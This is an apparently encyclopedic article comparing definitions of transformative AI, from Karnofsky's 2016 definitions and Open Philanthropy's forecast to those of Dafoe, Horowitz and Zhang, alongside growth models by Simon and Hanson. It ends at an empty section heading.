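# Definitions of Transformative AI in Economics and AI Research, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's Three Levels

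## The terms and measures behind the definitions

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society or the economy on a very large scale. The definition depends on the size of the change, not on how the system works, so an AI could qualify without thinking like a person or matching people at every task. AI policy researchers began using the term in 2016, and forecasters and economists have since applied it to changes of vastly different sizes.

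Two people can therefore both expect transformative AI and disagree about nearly all of its consequences. One may mean a change like electricity, which altered homes, factories and communication but did not by itself break the long-run pattern of economic growth, while the other may mean one like the industrial revolution, which did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found both usages. Consultancies and the White House were writing in 2018 that AI was already transforming business, while Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reserved the word for a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some economists have used a much lower threshold. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, mention a forecast in which "a transformative effect on growth" means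 that growth rates in developed countries double. By comparison, the industrial revolution raised the world growth rate about tenfold, according to the estimates given below.

### Three choices in every definition

Anyone who defines transformative AI has to choose whether to define it by a capability or an effect, how large the effect must be, and whether the effect must occur or only be possible.

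A capability definition describes what an AI system can do, while an effect definition describes what happens to the world because of it. Most of the field's older terms describe capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence, a term that Katja Grace and colleagues used in surveys of AI researchers, means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, is an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal draw the same distinction in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, where AGI concerns the technology and transformative AI concerns its outcomes.

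Researchers can test a capability in a laboratory before anybody deploys the system. Its effects depend on prices, laws and firms' willingness to reorganise, so they may arrive years later or not at all. A capability threshold defined in terms of human work can shift as that work changes. The investor Vinod Khosla proposes a threshold of AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that automation changes which tasks people do, because machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people performed in 1800, and people now do other things.

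An author can describe the size of the change with a historical comparison or a number. A comparison conveys scale, but readers may disagree about what counts as comparable. A number, such as 30% annual growth in world output, avoids that disagreement but leaves out changes that output statistics don't capture, such as a shift in military power.

The definitions also differ on whether the change has to happen. Karnofsky's wording covers AI that brings a transition about. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require only the potential to do so, because nobody can say for certain in advance what a type of system will lead to. They judged, for example, that widespread AI surveillance was already possible for a government with enough money, and that whether it would permanently weaken dissent depended more on politics than on technology. If potential is enough, the surveillance system counts as soon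 as someone can build it, rather than only once a government has used it to permanently weaken dissent. The looser test gives earlier warning, but it is also much harder to prove wrong, since a potential can go unrealised forever.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists who compare AI with electricity usually mean that it is a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought this concept into growth theory in a 1995 paper. Until then, according to Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, most formal theories of growth represented technology as a single number that multiplied output. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg singled out technologies that supply a generic function to many industries and make further invention in those industries worthwhile. One of their examples was the steam engine, which they said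 supplied rotary motion, though historians have sharply criticised that reading.

In a 2005 book, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar defined a general-purpose technology as one that starts with much room for improvement and eventually becomes widely used, has many different uses and creates many spillovers. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone later adopted this definition. A spillover here is an effect on other people's technologies, as when one inventor's advance makes something else cheaper or possible for the first time.

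Electricity meets every part of this definition. People had studied electricity and magnetism for about two centuries before the telegraph applied that knowledge in the early nineteenth century, and the first generators were crude. The spillovers are easiest to see in factories. A steam-powered plant ran its machines off one central drive shaft, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand nearest to it. With an electric motor on each machine, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This layout, together with better machine tools, led to Ford's assembly line, and the cars it produced helped create the suburbs. Electricity also made possible household appliances and, eventually, computers and the internet.

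Bekar and colleagues suggest judging how general electricity has become by imagining that it is gone and everyone has to use the next-best method. Semaphore and a fast mail service could stand in for the telephone, but the computer would have no substitute.

Bekar and colleagues also insist on defining general-purpose technologies by their features, not by their economy-wide effects. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, by contrast, require a general-purpose technology to have a protracted impact on the whole economy. Bekar and colleagues object that if the definition includes this impact, nobody can ask whether such technologies always have it. They give the example of lasers, which astronomers, shops and hospitals all use. Many things could not have existed without lasers, yet lasers fitted into the existing economy without causing great disruption.

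Someone who calls AI a general-purpose technology is claiming that it has wide use and many spillovers, but not necessarily that it will speed up growth, let alone cause a second industrial revolution. The definition also gives no exact date for when a technology qualifies. The electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, but economists can argue indefinitely about when it became one.

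### Growth accounting and doubling times

Definitions that do set a growth threshold rest on a small piece of arithmetic called growth accounting. It begins with a production function, an equation that relates an economy's output to what goes into it:

Y = A × K^a × L^b

Here Y is output, adjusted for inflation. K is capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and the like. L is labour, and A is total factor productivity, the efficiency with which the economy turns capital and labour into output. Taking logarithms and differentiating over time turns this product into a sum of growth rates:

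growth of Y = growth of A + (a × growth of K) + (b × growth of L)

If markets are competitive and a and b add up to one, then a is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and b is the share that goes to workers. Statisticians can measure everything in the equation except A, so economists find the growth of A by subtraction. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, with a capital share of 0.4 and a labour share of 0.6. Capital accounts for 1.2 points of growth and labour for 0.6. The remaining 1.2 points are productivity growth. That remainder includes the effects of better technology, but also those of better management and any errors in measuring the inputs.

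The same equation shows how much productivity growth very fast output growth would require. Over long periods capital tends to grow about as fast as output, since people invest a fairly steady fraction of what they produce. If labour keeps growing at 1% and the shares stay the same, output growth of 30% a year would require total factor productivity to rise by more than 17% a year, some fourteen times the rate in the example. If machines could replace workers, the effective supply of labour could grow as fast as people could build the machines, and most of that productivity growth would no longer be needed. This is why economists who take very fast growth seriously talk so much about substitution for labour.

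A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time. Output that grows at a rate of g a year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer.

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 315 years | 1.02 times the start |
| 2.2% | 32 years | 1.24 times |
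| 3% | 23 years | 1.34 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

The top two rates are estimates for the world before and after industrialisation took hold. The economic historian Angus Maddison, in *The World Economy* (2001), put the growth of world output at about 0.22% a year between 1000 and 1820 and about 2.2% a year between 1820 and 1998. His evidence for the earlier period is thin, but no plausible correction would raise its rate to 2.2%, because output would then have multiplied some sixty million times by 1820. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention 30% growth as one suggested marker of transformative AI and describe it as roughly ten times the average of the Industrial Age, which implies an average closer to 3%.

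The change brought by the industrial revolution also lasted, whereas bursts of prosperity in earlier societies died away. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone follow the historian Joel Mokyr in treating it as a phase transition, after which the economy's old parameters no longer applied.

### Simon and Hanson on machines that replace workers

Economists described AI that could change the economy decades before anyone called it transformative. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, did so in purely economic terms. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone credit his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) with the idea of machines that could substitute for any human function in an organisation, but Simon had already expressed this idea by 1960. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes a 1960 essay in which Simon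 predicted that, in much less than twenty-five years, people would have the technical means of replacing "any and all human functions in organizations".

This forecast of capability failed badly, but Simon expected the capability to have surprisingly mild effects. He wrote that the power to build thinking machines "says nothing of how we shall use them", and he predicted their use from the principle of comparative advantage, under which each task goes to the person or machine that is relatively better at it. If computers do arithmetic a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper but take dictation only a hundred times faster than a stenographer, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computer is faster than both. By the same reasoning, executives would hand investment decisions to computers and keep handling grievances themselves.

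Simon was not much worried about wages either. According to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), his 1965 book argued that new technology should raise average wages if capital becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods, a result later economists reached independently. In a 1966 reply to the economist Robert Heilbroner in The New York Review of Books, Simon granted that automation had displaced workers from farming and manufacturing, but denied that it had on balance displaced them from the labour market.

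Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), started from much the same capability and got a far more violent effect. He took a standard growth model and let labour consist of humans plus machines intelligent enough to replace them. In the simplest version human labour has a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. The human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. Steady growth of output then works out as:

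(technology growth + labour weight × population growth + computer weight × rate of price decline) ÷ (1 − other capital's weight − computer weight)

While machines are too expensive to replace people, this comes to (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) ÷ 0.48, or 4.3% a year, and output doubles every 16 years. Once machines take over human jobs, labour's weight passes to computers, raising theirs from 0.02 to 0.27, and human population growth drops out of the calculation. Growth becomes (1 + 9.4) ÷ 0.23, or 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. (Hanson's rates are continuously compounded, so 45% is about 57% over a full year.) The falling price of computers, previously a minor influence on growth, becomes the main one. The divisor also shrinks, because extra output now buys more machine workers, which produce more output.

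Hanson called these parameters conservative, and within the model they are, since technology improves no faster when the economy grows faster. Other assumptions are more generous, including that new capital appears instantly and never wears out, and that computer prices keep halving throughout the calculation. The result is sensitive to work that only people can do. If such work keeps a weight of just 0.05, the doubling time lengthens from 18 months to 27. Hanson also relied on his 1998 extrapolation of past growth. His median forecast was that the world economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. He attached large uncertainties to this forecast, and no such change had happened by the end of 2025.

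Hanson disagrees with Simon about what comparative advantage protects. It guarantees that people will be relatively better at some work, but not how much that work pays. In Hanson's model, the number of machine workers grows as fast as demand for them, so human pay falls along with the price of computers and might fall below subsistence. People could still grow rich as owners of capital. Simon's reassuring result about wages does not carry over because Hanson assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output, which allows the pay of humans and machines to fall together.

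In Hanson's model, computers take over one kind of job after another as they get cheaper, with no single moment at which machine intelligence arrives. Growth stays ordinary while computers do only a few kinds of job, but the change can be quick once it is under way. In one of his examples, jobs are ranked by people's advantage over machines, and that advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one-quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three-quarters in four years.

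## Karnofsky's two definitions, 2016

While Simon and Hanson wanted to know what thinking machines would do to wages and growth, Holden Karnofsky had to decide where to give money. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its staff practised what they called hits-based giving, in which one huge success can make up for many failed grants. Their model was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the Green Revolution in agriculture, which some people credit with saving over a billion lives.

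A funder who works this way needs to know how big the biggest success could be. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) suggested asking of any cause, "What's the highest imaginable impact here?" In US policy, the staff had looked at reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For some causes, Karnofsky went further and asked whether anything in the field could compare with the most significant developments in history. He thought the answer was usually no, but AI seemed to be an exception.

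Existing terms did not suit this question. An earlier Open Philanthropy review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had described the subject as algorithms that could do many or all of the cognitive tasks humans do. That describes what AI can do, whereas Karnofsky measured a cause's importance by how many people it affects and how deeply. He also wanted to set aside debates with no bearing on impact, such as whether an AI might have humanlike consciousness.

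### The two definitions

People usually quote Definition 1, under which an AI system is transformative if it brings about a transition at least "comparable to" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky chose these two events because he believed each had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

He admitted that this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed Definition 2, partly to help people decide at some future date whether transformative AI had arrived. AI meets it by passing any one of three tests, which Karnofsky left unnamed:

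- The research test: AI can do everything human scientists would have to do, without their help, to develop some other technology, and that technology eventually gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of Definition 1.
- The work test: AI can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of world wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
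- The AI-technology test: a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

An AI that invents a very cheap source of energy would fall under the research test, because the energy source itself changes the world. An AI surveillance network that changes how states rule would fall under the AI-technology test.

The work test has two thresholds because jobs and wages are spread differently. In a world of ten workers, two might earn 100 each and the other eight 10 each. An AI that can replace only the two high earners covers a fifth of the jobs but 71% of the wages, so it passes. An AI that can replace only the other eight also passes, because it covers most of the jobs, though only 29% of the wages. An AI that could do well-paid office work but no physical work might therefore qualify, if such office work earned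 more than half of all wages in 2016.

The cost condition is fairly weak, since a machine can meet it by costing the same as the worker it replaces, which saves the employer nothing. The upheaval would come from supply, as in Hanson's model, because factories can build more machines much faster than families and schools can raise and train more workers.

### Where the definitions come apart

Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other, although he thought AI that met Definition 2 would quite likely meet Definition 1 as well.

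Because of the work test, AI systems can meet Definition 2 without meeting Definition 1. Suppose that in 2035 a company builds systems that can do the tasks behind 60% of 2016 wages at competitive prices. Governments fear mass unemployment and license the systems for only a few industries, and the world economy keeps growing at 3% a year. The systems pass the work test, which depends only on what they can do and at what cost, but they fail Definition 1 because no transition has followed.

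The research test has a smaller gap of the same kind. It requires that a technology transform the world and that AI be capable of developing it alone, but not that AI actually develop it. If human engineers developed it first, the AI would pass on a literal reading without having caused any of the change. The AI-technology test almost rules this out, since a technology that is the main driver of a transition has surely helped to precipitate it.

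AI could also meet Definition 1 without meeting Definition 2. Suppose AI systems excel at proposing new materials and designing experiments, but still need human scientists to run the laboratories and notice when a result is wrong. Together they develop energy and manufacturing methods that change the economy as thoroughly as industrialisation did, which would have taken centuries without the AI. The systems meet Definition 1, but they fail the research test because they could not have done the scientists' whole job unaided. They fail the work test if they can do only a small part of the world's paid work, and they fail the AI-technology test because cheap energy isn't an AI-centred technology.

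Anyone using Definition 2 as a checklist would then report that transformative AI had not arrived, even though a transition caused by AI was already under way. Karnofsky insisted on "unaided" to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016. He thought people and AI might well make faster progress together, and did not expect AI to work alone in practice.

The date in the work test also affects what counts. Karnofsky did not explain it, beyond saying that AI of this kind would probably transform the economy "relative to today". If the test used the current year's jobs, AI could take over a third of all paid work, then a third of the work that replaced it, and so on for decades without ever reaching half. Fixing the list at 2016 avoids this problem, because every task on it that AI has learned stays in the count.

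A fixed list of work becomes outdated. By the time AI can do most of the work of 2016, that work might make up only a small part of the economy, and automating what remained of it would change little. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, machines have probably passed a similar test for the tasks of 1800. The industrial revolution accompanied that change, which counts in Karnofsky's favour. But machines had about two centuries to pass that test, and the work test sets no time limit for AI.

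### Transformative without being general

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a mostly less restrictive term than superintelligence, artificial general intelligence or high-level machine intelligence. An AI could be far better than people in a few important fields, incompetent in others, and still transform the world.

Karnofsky imagined systems that read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, speeding up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. He also imagined systems that accelerate only a few highly important sciences. His third example was AI that does the work of interpreting surveillance data, though he was less sure of this one and said it would depend on how events played out.

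Karnofsky had two reasons for including narrow systems. First, their risks and benefits could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. In his companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that a globally catastrophic accident makes sense only for certain kinds of transformative AI, while misuse by an authoritarian government could involve other kinds. Second, if there are many ways to build transformative AI, and some don't require copying most of what a brain does, it is more likely to arrive soon.

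In a footnote to the version on Open Philanthropy's old website, Karnofsky wrote that a fully general AI would meet Definition 2 unless it cost more than the people it could replace. He considered this exception minor because computing has generally become cheaper quite quickly.

### The forecast of at least 10%

Karnofsky estimated that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, by 2036. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He used Definition 2 where he needed detail, so the forecast is partly about AI's capabilities and could come true before the economy changes much.

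Karnofsky chose twenty years because philanthropic funders may need decades to build up a research field, so something that might happen in twenty years is already urgent for them.

Karnofsky found the public evidence of little help. Of the surveys, he found Müller and Bostrom's from 2014 the most useful. They asked researchers when there would be a 10% chance of AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within his twenty-year window. But he suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff. The dates might also be too early if enthusiasts were more willing to take part, or too late if respondents had overlooked how fast the field was growing. Another approach compared computers with estimates of the brain's processing power. Computers might already have caught up, but that was very weak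 evidence of when anyone would know how to program them.

Karnofsky put more weight on long conversations with three technical advisers who were also his friends: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google Brain, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford. The main issue was whether each intellectual skill needs its own specialised algorithm or whether a few general methods could cover most of them. If each does, progress would take a very large number of separate insights. Karnofsky thought the question was open, but recent results from deep learning, which fits large neural networks to data, were evidence for general methods. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Deep learning had also brought rapid progress in speech recognition and Go.

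The advisers and three other early-career researchers then drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do but AI could not. It was not clear that the list was long. Many of the problems seemed like they might share solutions, and none obviously needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought that one to three further breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. The group's combined estimates suggested a probability of 10% or more.

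Outsiders could not check most of this because the list was unpublished and the conversations were private. Karnofsky conceded that he could not expect his post to be very convincing. He did say what would have changed his mind, such as a longer and more varied list of problems. As one comparison, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years at 5% or less.

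The history of AI forecasting made Karnofsky somewhat cautious. Researchers had been far too optimistic at least once, in the period before the mid-1970s when Simon made his failed prediction, and Karnofsky thought there was a substantial chance that he would have believed them. He saw little sign that they had repeated the mistake since then.

Simply counting past transitions would also give a much lower figure. Two in about 10,000 years is two in 500 twenty-year periods, or 0.4% per period, and Karnofsky's 10% is 25 times that. He replied that each revolution had sped up innovation and so had arguably made another more likely. This is reasonable, but it doesn't yield a number, so the forecast still depends mostly on the advisers' judgment.

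For Karnofsky's purpose, the probability only had to be more than negligible. In the companion post, he argued that the stakes were high enough to matter even after discounting them for a 10% chance. He also said that most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI, not from smaller developments such as self-driving cars. His argument works only if "transformative" refers to an enormous change.

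### How large a change Open Philanthropy meant

Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, wrote in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (2019) that, in Open Philanthropy's experience, most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He partly blamed the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds like Definition 1 but usually refers to a much smaller change. Someone thinking of that smaller change would find a 10% chance of it by 2036 oddly low, while someone using Karnofsky's meaning may find the same figure startlingly high.

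Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy have also worded the definition differently since then. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky used the phrase "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", which leaves out the historical comparison. Open Philanthropy (2024) described transformative AI on a staff page as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence. This defines the term by capability, so a narrow system that transformed the economy would no longer clearly fit.

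Muehlhauser tried to prevent the misunderstanding with a chart he had made for a personal project that grew out of his work at Open Philanthropy. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, he looked for measures of human well-being and empowerment with estimates going back to 1000 BCE, and settled on six.

| Measure | What it stands for | What the estimates show |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Physical health | 25 to 30 years before industrialisation; about 36 years more by 2000 |
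| World output per person, in 1990 dollars | Economic well-being | $90 to $200 until 1800; $300 in 1850; $679 in 1900; $6,539 in 2000 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Economic well-being | Nearly everyone for most of history; falling since 1820 |
| Energy captured per person, as food, fuel and materials | Power to get things done | A very slow rise until just after 1800, then a steep one |
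| War-making capacity | Technological power | Under 0.2 points before 1600; 250 points for the West in 2000 |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Political freedom | 0.69% in 1800, then a steep rise |

Muehlhauser used war-making capacity, as scored by the historian Ian Morris, as a measure of well-being. He chose this odd measure because military technology tends to advance along with more useful technology. For example, people who can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly passengers and goods.

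All six lines are nearly flat for almost three thousand years and bend sharply soon after 1800. No other event in recorded history shows up on a similar scale, though the data start too late to include the agricultural revolution. By Muehlhauser's estimates, the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's people, the First World War 0.8% and the Second World War 2.9%. Even the First World War and the 1918 influenza together, at 4.1%, did not halt the upward trends. He also cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy, less than a tenth of the gain since industrialisation.

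The flat part of the chart is less certain than it looks. Muehlhauser had few early figures for life expectancy or poverty, so he filled the gaps with smooth, slowly rising lines, in which even a severe plague could not have shown up. His case against the Black Death therefore depends on other evidence, mainly that populations usually recovered from such losses within decades. The death toll is also very rough, because he took the geometric mean of a low estimate of 21 million and a high one of 68 million. The democracy figures begin in 1800, and he set everything earlier to zero. Morris's figures for energy and war cover only the leading regions of East and West, and Muehlhauser guessed that a worldwide energy curve would bend less sharply.

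The scale of a chart can also mislead. On an ordinary axis, steady percentage growth looks flat and then explosive, even if nothing special happened at the apparent bend. A logarithmic axis shows the same growth as a straight line. The blog post *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017) agreed with Muehlhauser about the size of the gains but questioned how sharp the turn was. In his companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, Muehlhauser noted that the jump between 1800 and 1870 still appears on a logarithmic scale.

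The six measures are also not independent, because people in richer societies tend to capture more energy and live longer. Muehlhauser found no long-run data on happiness or community life, and he doubted that happiness had risen as dramatically as the rest. He would have preferred to measure political freedom by the extent of slavery rather than democracy, but he gave up trying to estimate slavery worldwide and suspected that it might not have followed the same curve.

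These faults matter more for the cause of the change than for its size. World output per person rose more than thirtyfold after 1800, and no likely error in the early figures would make that look like an ordinary fluctuation. But Muehlhauser assumed that the industrial revolution caused all six bends, and called this assumption "quite plausibly wrong". Some historians trace the industrial revolution back to the Black Death, by way of the Renaissance and the Scientific Revolution. Muehlhauser found that chain too speculative. If it were true, though, a plague would have helped to precipitate the largest transition in recorded history, so whether something meets Definition 1 also depends on how far back one traces causes.

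A transformative change can be harmful. Muehlhauser counted a "reverse industrial revolution", which would return people to pre-industrial conditions, as transformative. He guessed that he would start to worry seriously about one if a catastrophe killed 15% of humanity. He called this threshold somewhat arbitrary, having multiplied the 4.1% toll of the First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic by four and rounded down. He added that a worldwide authoritarian government might do comparable damage with far fewer deaths.

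Muehlhauser's 2019 note also clarifies what the forecast's date means. Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that, within a few decades, developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, but it did not necessarily expect people to see that impact by then. Muehlhauser suggested that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although in the estimates he used, more than nine-tenths of the rise in world output per person between 1800 and 2000 came after 1900. Ordinary economic growth in 2036 would therefore not show that the forecast had failed, and it might take decades more to find out whether it had.

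## Dafoe and other early users of the term, 2018 to 2019

Within three years of Karnofsky's post, political scientists and forecasters had given "transformative AI" four more meanings. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, wrote *AI Governance* (2018) as a research agenda for a new field. He defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He quoted Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and thought AI would probably bring change on that scale within the century. But nobody knew which capabilities would matter most, so he wanted researchers to study a wider range of them.

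Dafoe used "advanced" to mean much more capable than the systems of 2018, though not necessarily general. The word "could" means that a system can meet the definition even if the change never happens.

### Welfare, wealth and power

Of the three nouns, "wealth" is closest to what growth statistics measure, but Dafoe also included inequality within and between countries, which total output doesn't show. For example, if a country's output stays at 100, growth is zero even if the richest tenth's income rises from 30 to 60 and everyone else's falls from 70 to 40.

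"Welfare" adds health and well-being. A cheap cure for a common disease might add little to output, and could even reduce hospital spending, but people would live longer. He also listed radical changes to job security, which can make people's lives much worse even when their average income does not fall.

"Power" is the part of Dafoe's definition furthest from economics. One of his examples is state repression. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift control from the public to elites, and especially to leaders. A ruler who can spot opponents early, and whose weapons need no soldiers, depends on far fewer people's cooperation. He also thought AI could strengthen democracy by enabling new kinds of collective decision-making and accountability, so a radical change in power could favor either elites or the public.

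Dafoe's other main example is nuclear stability. Nuclear states deter one another because each expects to have enough weapons left after an attack to strike back. His slides for a talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, list ways AI might undermine this deterrence, including better intelligence, cyberattacks and drones that make an enemy's weapons easier to destroy. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might be tempted to attack first. AI could therefore change the balance of power before anyone fired a missile, and without affecting economic output.

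Dafoe added that the belief alone that AI had such military potential could cause a radical break with the existing order. Governments might take over AI development and spend heavily on a race. AI could then change world politics before the feared capability worked, or even if it never did. His definition leaves unclear whether such an AI would count as transformative, because people's expectations would have caused most of the change.

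The definition joins its three nouns with "or", so a radical change in any one of them is enough. But he gave no way to tell when a change is radical, and power has no agreed unit. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone later criticized the definition for this.

### Dafoe's intermediate size

In a footnote, Dafoe wrote that people used "transformative" for anything from the mundane reorganisation of industries to change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which he called "revolutionary impacts". He himself used "transformative" for impacts of intermediate magnitude.

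He saw drawbacks to both wide and narrow definitions. A wide definition lets researchers learn from, and contribute to, the broader discussion of AI's effects, most of which is not about revolutionary change. But it may also distract them from the most important effects and spread their efforts too thin. A narrow definition keeps researchers focused on the largest effects but cuts them off from that broader discussion.

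He preferred the middle course partly because enormous changes can begin with things that look small. He suggested that most people would not have seen anything revolutionary in the first domesticated plants or the first steam engines. In another footnote he mentioned penicillin, which took about ten years to go from Alexander Fleming's discovery to a convincing demonstration and a major funder's interest. Inventors can misjudge their own work too. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years.

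These cases are a good reason to watch small developments, but a weaker reason to choose an intermediate definition. Someone who didn't see an early steam engine as revolutionary probably wouldn't have seen it as radical either. To catch such cases early, researchers would also have to watch some of the mundane changes that the definition leaves out.

The footnote can also be read in two ways. "Intermediate magnitude" suggests an upper limit as well as a lower one, which would exclude the largest changes. But Dafoe wrote that he was drawing the line at innovations that could induce radical changes, which sets only a minimum. The second reading fits the rest of the agenda better, because he discussed superintelligence under the heading of transformative AI and expected it to bring changes more profound than the industrial revolution.

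The best clue to where the minimum lies is in his introduction, which describes possible changes in the same three things that would be "comparable to the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution". The word "even" implies that the nuclear revolution was the smaller of the two. Nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy but not long-run output growth, so a definition with its minimum near that level includes much that Karnofsky's excludes.

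He put the chance of such AI at about 10% within a decade and 25% within two. These figures came from a survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be better than all humans at all tasks. He therefore used a forecast of one very demanding capability to estimate the chance of a much broader set of possibilities. If narrower systems could also change power radically, the chance of transformative AI in his sense should be higher than the survey figures.

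Four years later, Dafoe described a larger possible change in *AI Governance*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* with the same main title as the agenda. He wrote that in the coming decades AI could transform welfare, wealth and power "to an extent greater than the nuclear revolution or industrial revolution". The agenda had described a change "comparable to" those revolutions, in welfare, wealth "or" power. The probabilities he cited had hardly changed. In a newer survey, machine learning researchers gave an 8% chance of broadly human-level AI within one decade and 22% within two.

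He also gave a reason why wealth and power might change together. Over the past two centuries, new technology had on balance favoured workers and liberal institutions. He argued that this may have been because economies and armies needed them to use the technology, and that AI might end that need.

The stronger wording is a forecast and does not replace the 2018 definition. To define transformative AI in the chapter, Dafoe quoted both Karnofsky's version and his own without choosing between them.

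### Horowitz and the space below superintelligence

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) used the term for a level of capability. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he placed AI systems on a spectrum from narrow AI, such as the Go program AlphaGo, which does one specific task, to superintelligent general AI. Transformative AI lies in the middle, "though perhaps leaning toward artificial general intelligence", and can do more than a narrow task such as playing a video game.

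Horowitz credited this passage to Dafoe's slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, but his wording does not appear in them. One slide, headed "Narrow Transformative Capabilities", lists finance, cyber operations, surveillance and the manipulation of social networks. Dafoe thought such capabilities were most likely in narrow domains, where data are plentiful or developers can simulate the environment. By Dafoe's account, a system could be both narrow and transformative, which Horowitz's spectrum rules out.

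The spectrum also gives odd results at both ends. A program that translates letters, plays several games and answers simple questions would count as transformative even if nobody used it, but a superintelligence would not, although it would probably change the world more than anything else on the spectrum.

Much of the rest of the article explains why capability is a poor guide to effects. Horowitz regarded AI as a general-purpose technology and expected its narrow applications to be the most likely to affect armed forces, and with them the balance of power, over the next two decades. He also argued that a technology's effect depends at least as much on how organisations use it as on the technology itself. The British navy, for example, invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw its planes as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies transformed naval warfare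 by using carriers as mobile airfields.

Narrow AI that changed the balance of power that much could be transformative under Dafoe's definition, but Horowitz's definition excludes narrow AI whatever its effects. Horowitz introduced the term only in passing, to distinguish his actual subject from it, so little in his article depends on it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still listed his definition as one of four existing definitions of transformative AI.

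### Zhang and Dafoe's industrial comparison

Another of the four definitions comes from Zhang and Dafoe's (2019) public opinion report, *Artificial Intelligence*, based on a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. The report describes transformative AI as advanced systems "whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution".

This sentence appears at the back of the report, in a description of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and is not part of the survey. Zhang and Dafoe asked people about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines that can do almost all of today's economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent saw a 54% chance of it by 2028. About 31% of respondents supported developing it and 27% were opposed. These answers are about what machines can do, so they do not show what Americans thought about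 change on the scale of the industrial revolution or when they expected it.

The description shows how unsettled the term was. In August 2018 the Centre's director had recommended an intermediate meaning and reserved "revolutionary" for change on the scale of the industrial revolution. By January 2019 the Centre was comparing its own subject to the industrial revolution. The new wording was still looser than Karnofsky's, because it covered systems whose impacts "may be" that large, and only in the long term.

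### Half of all work: the expert survey

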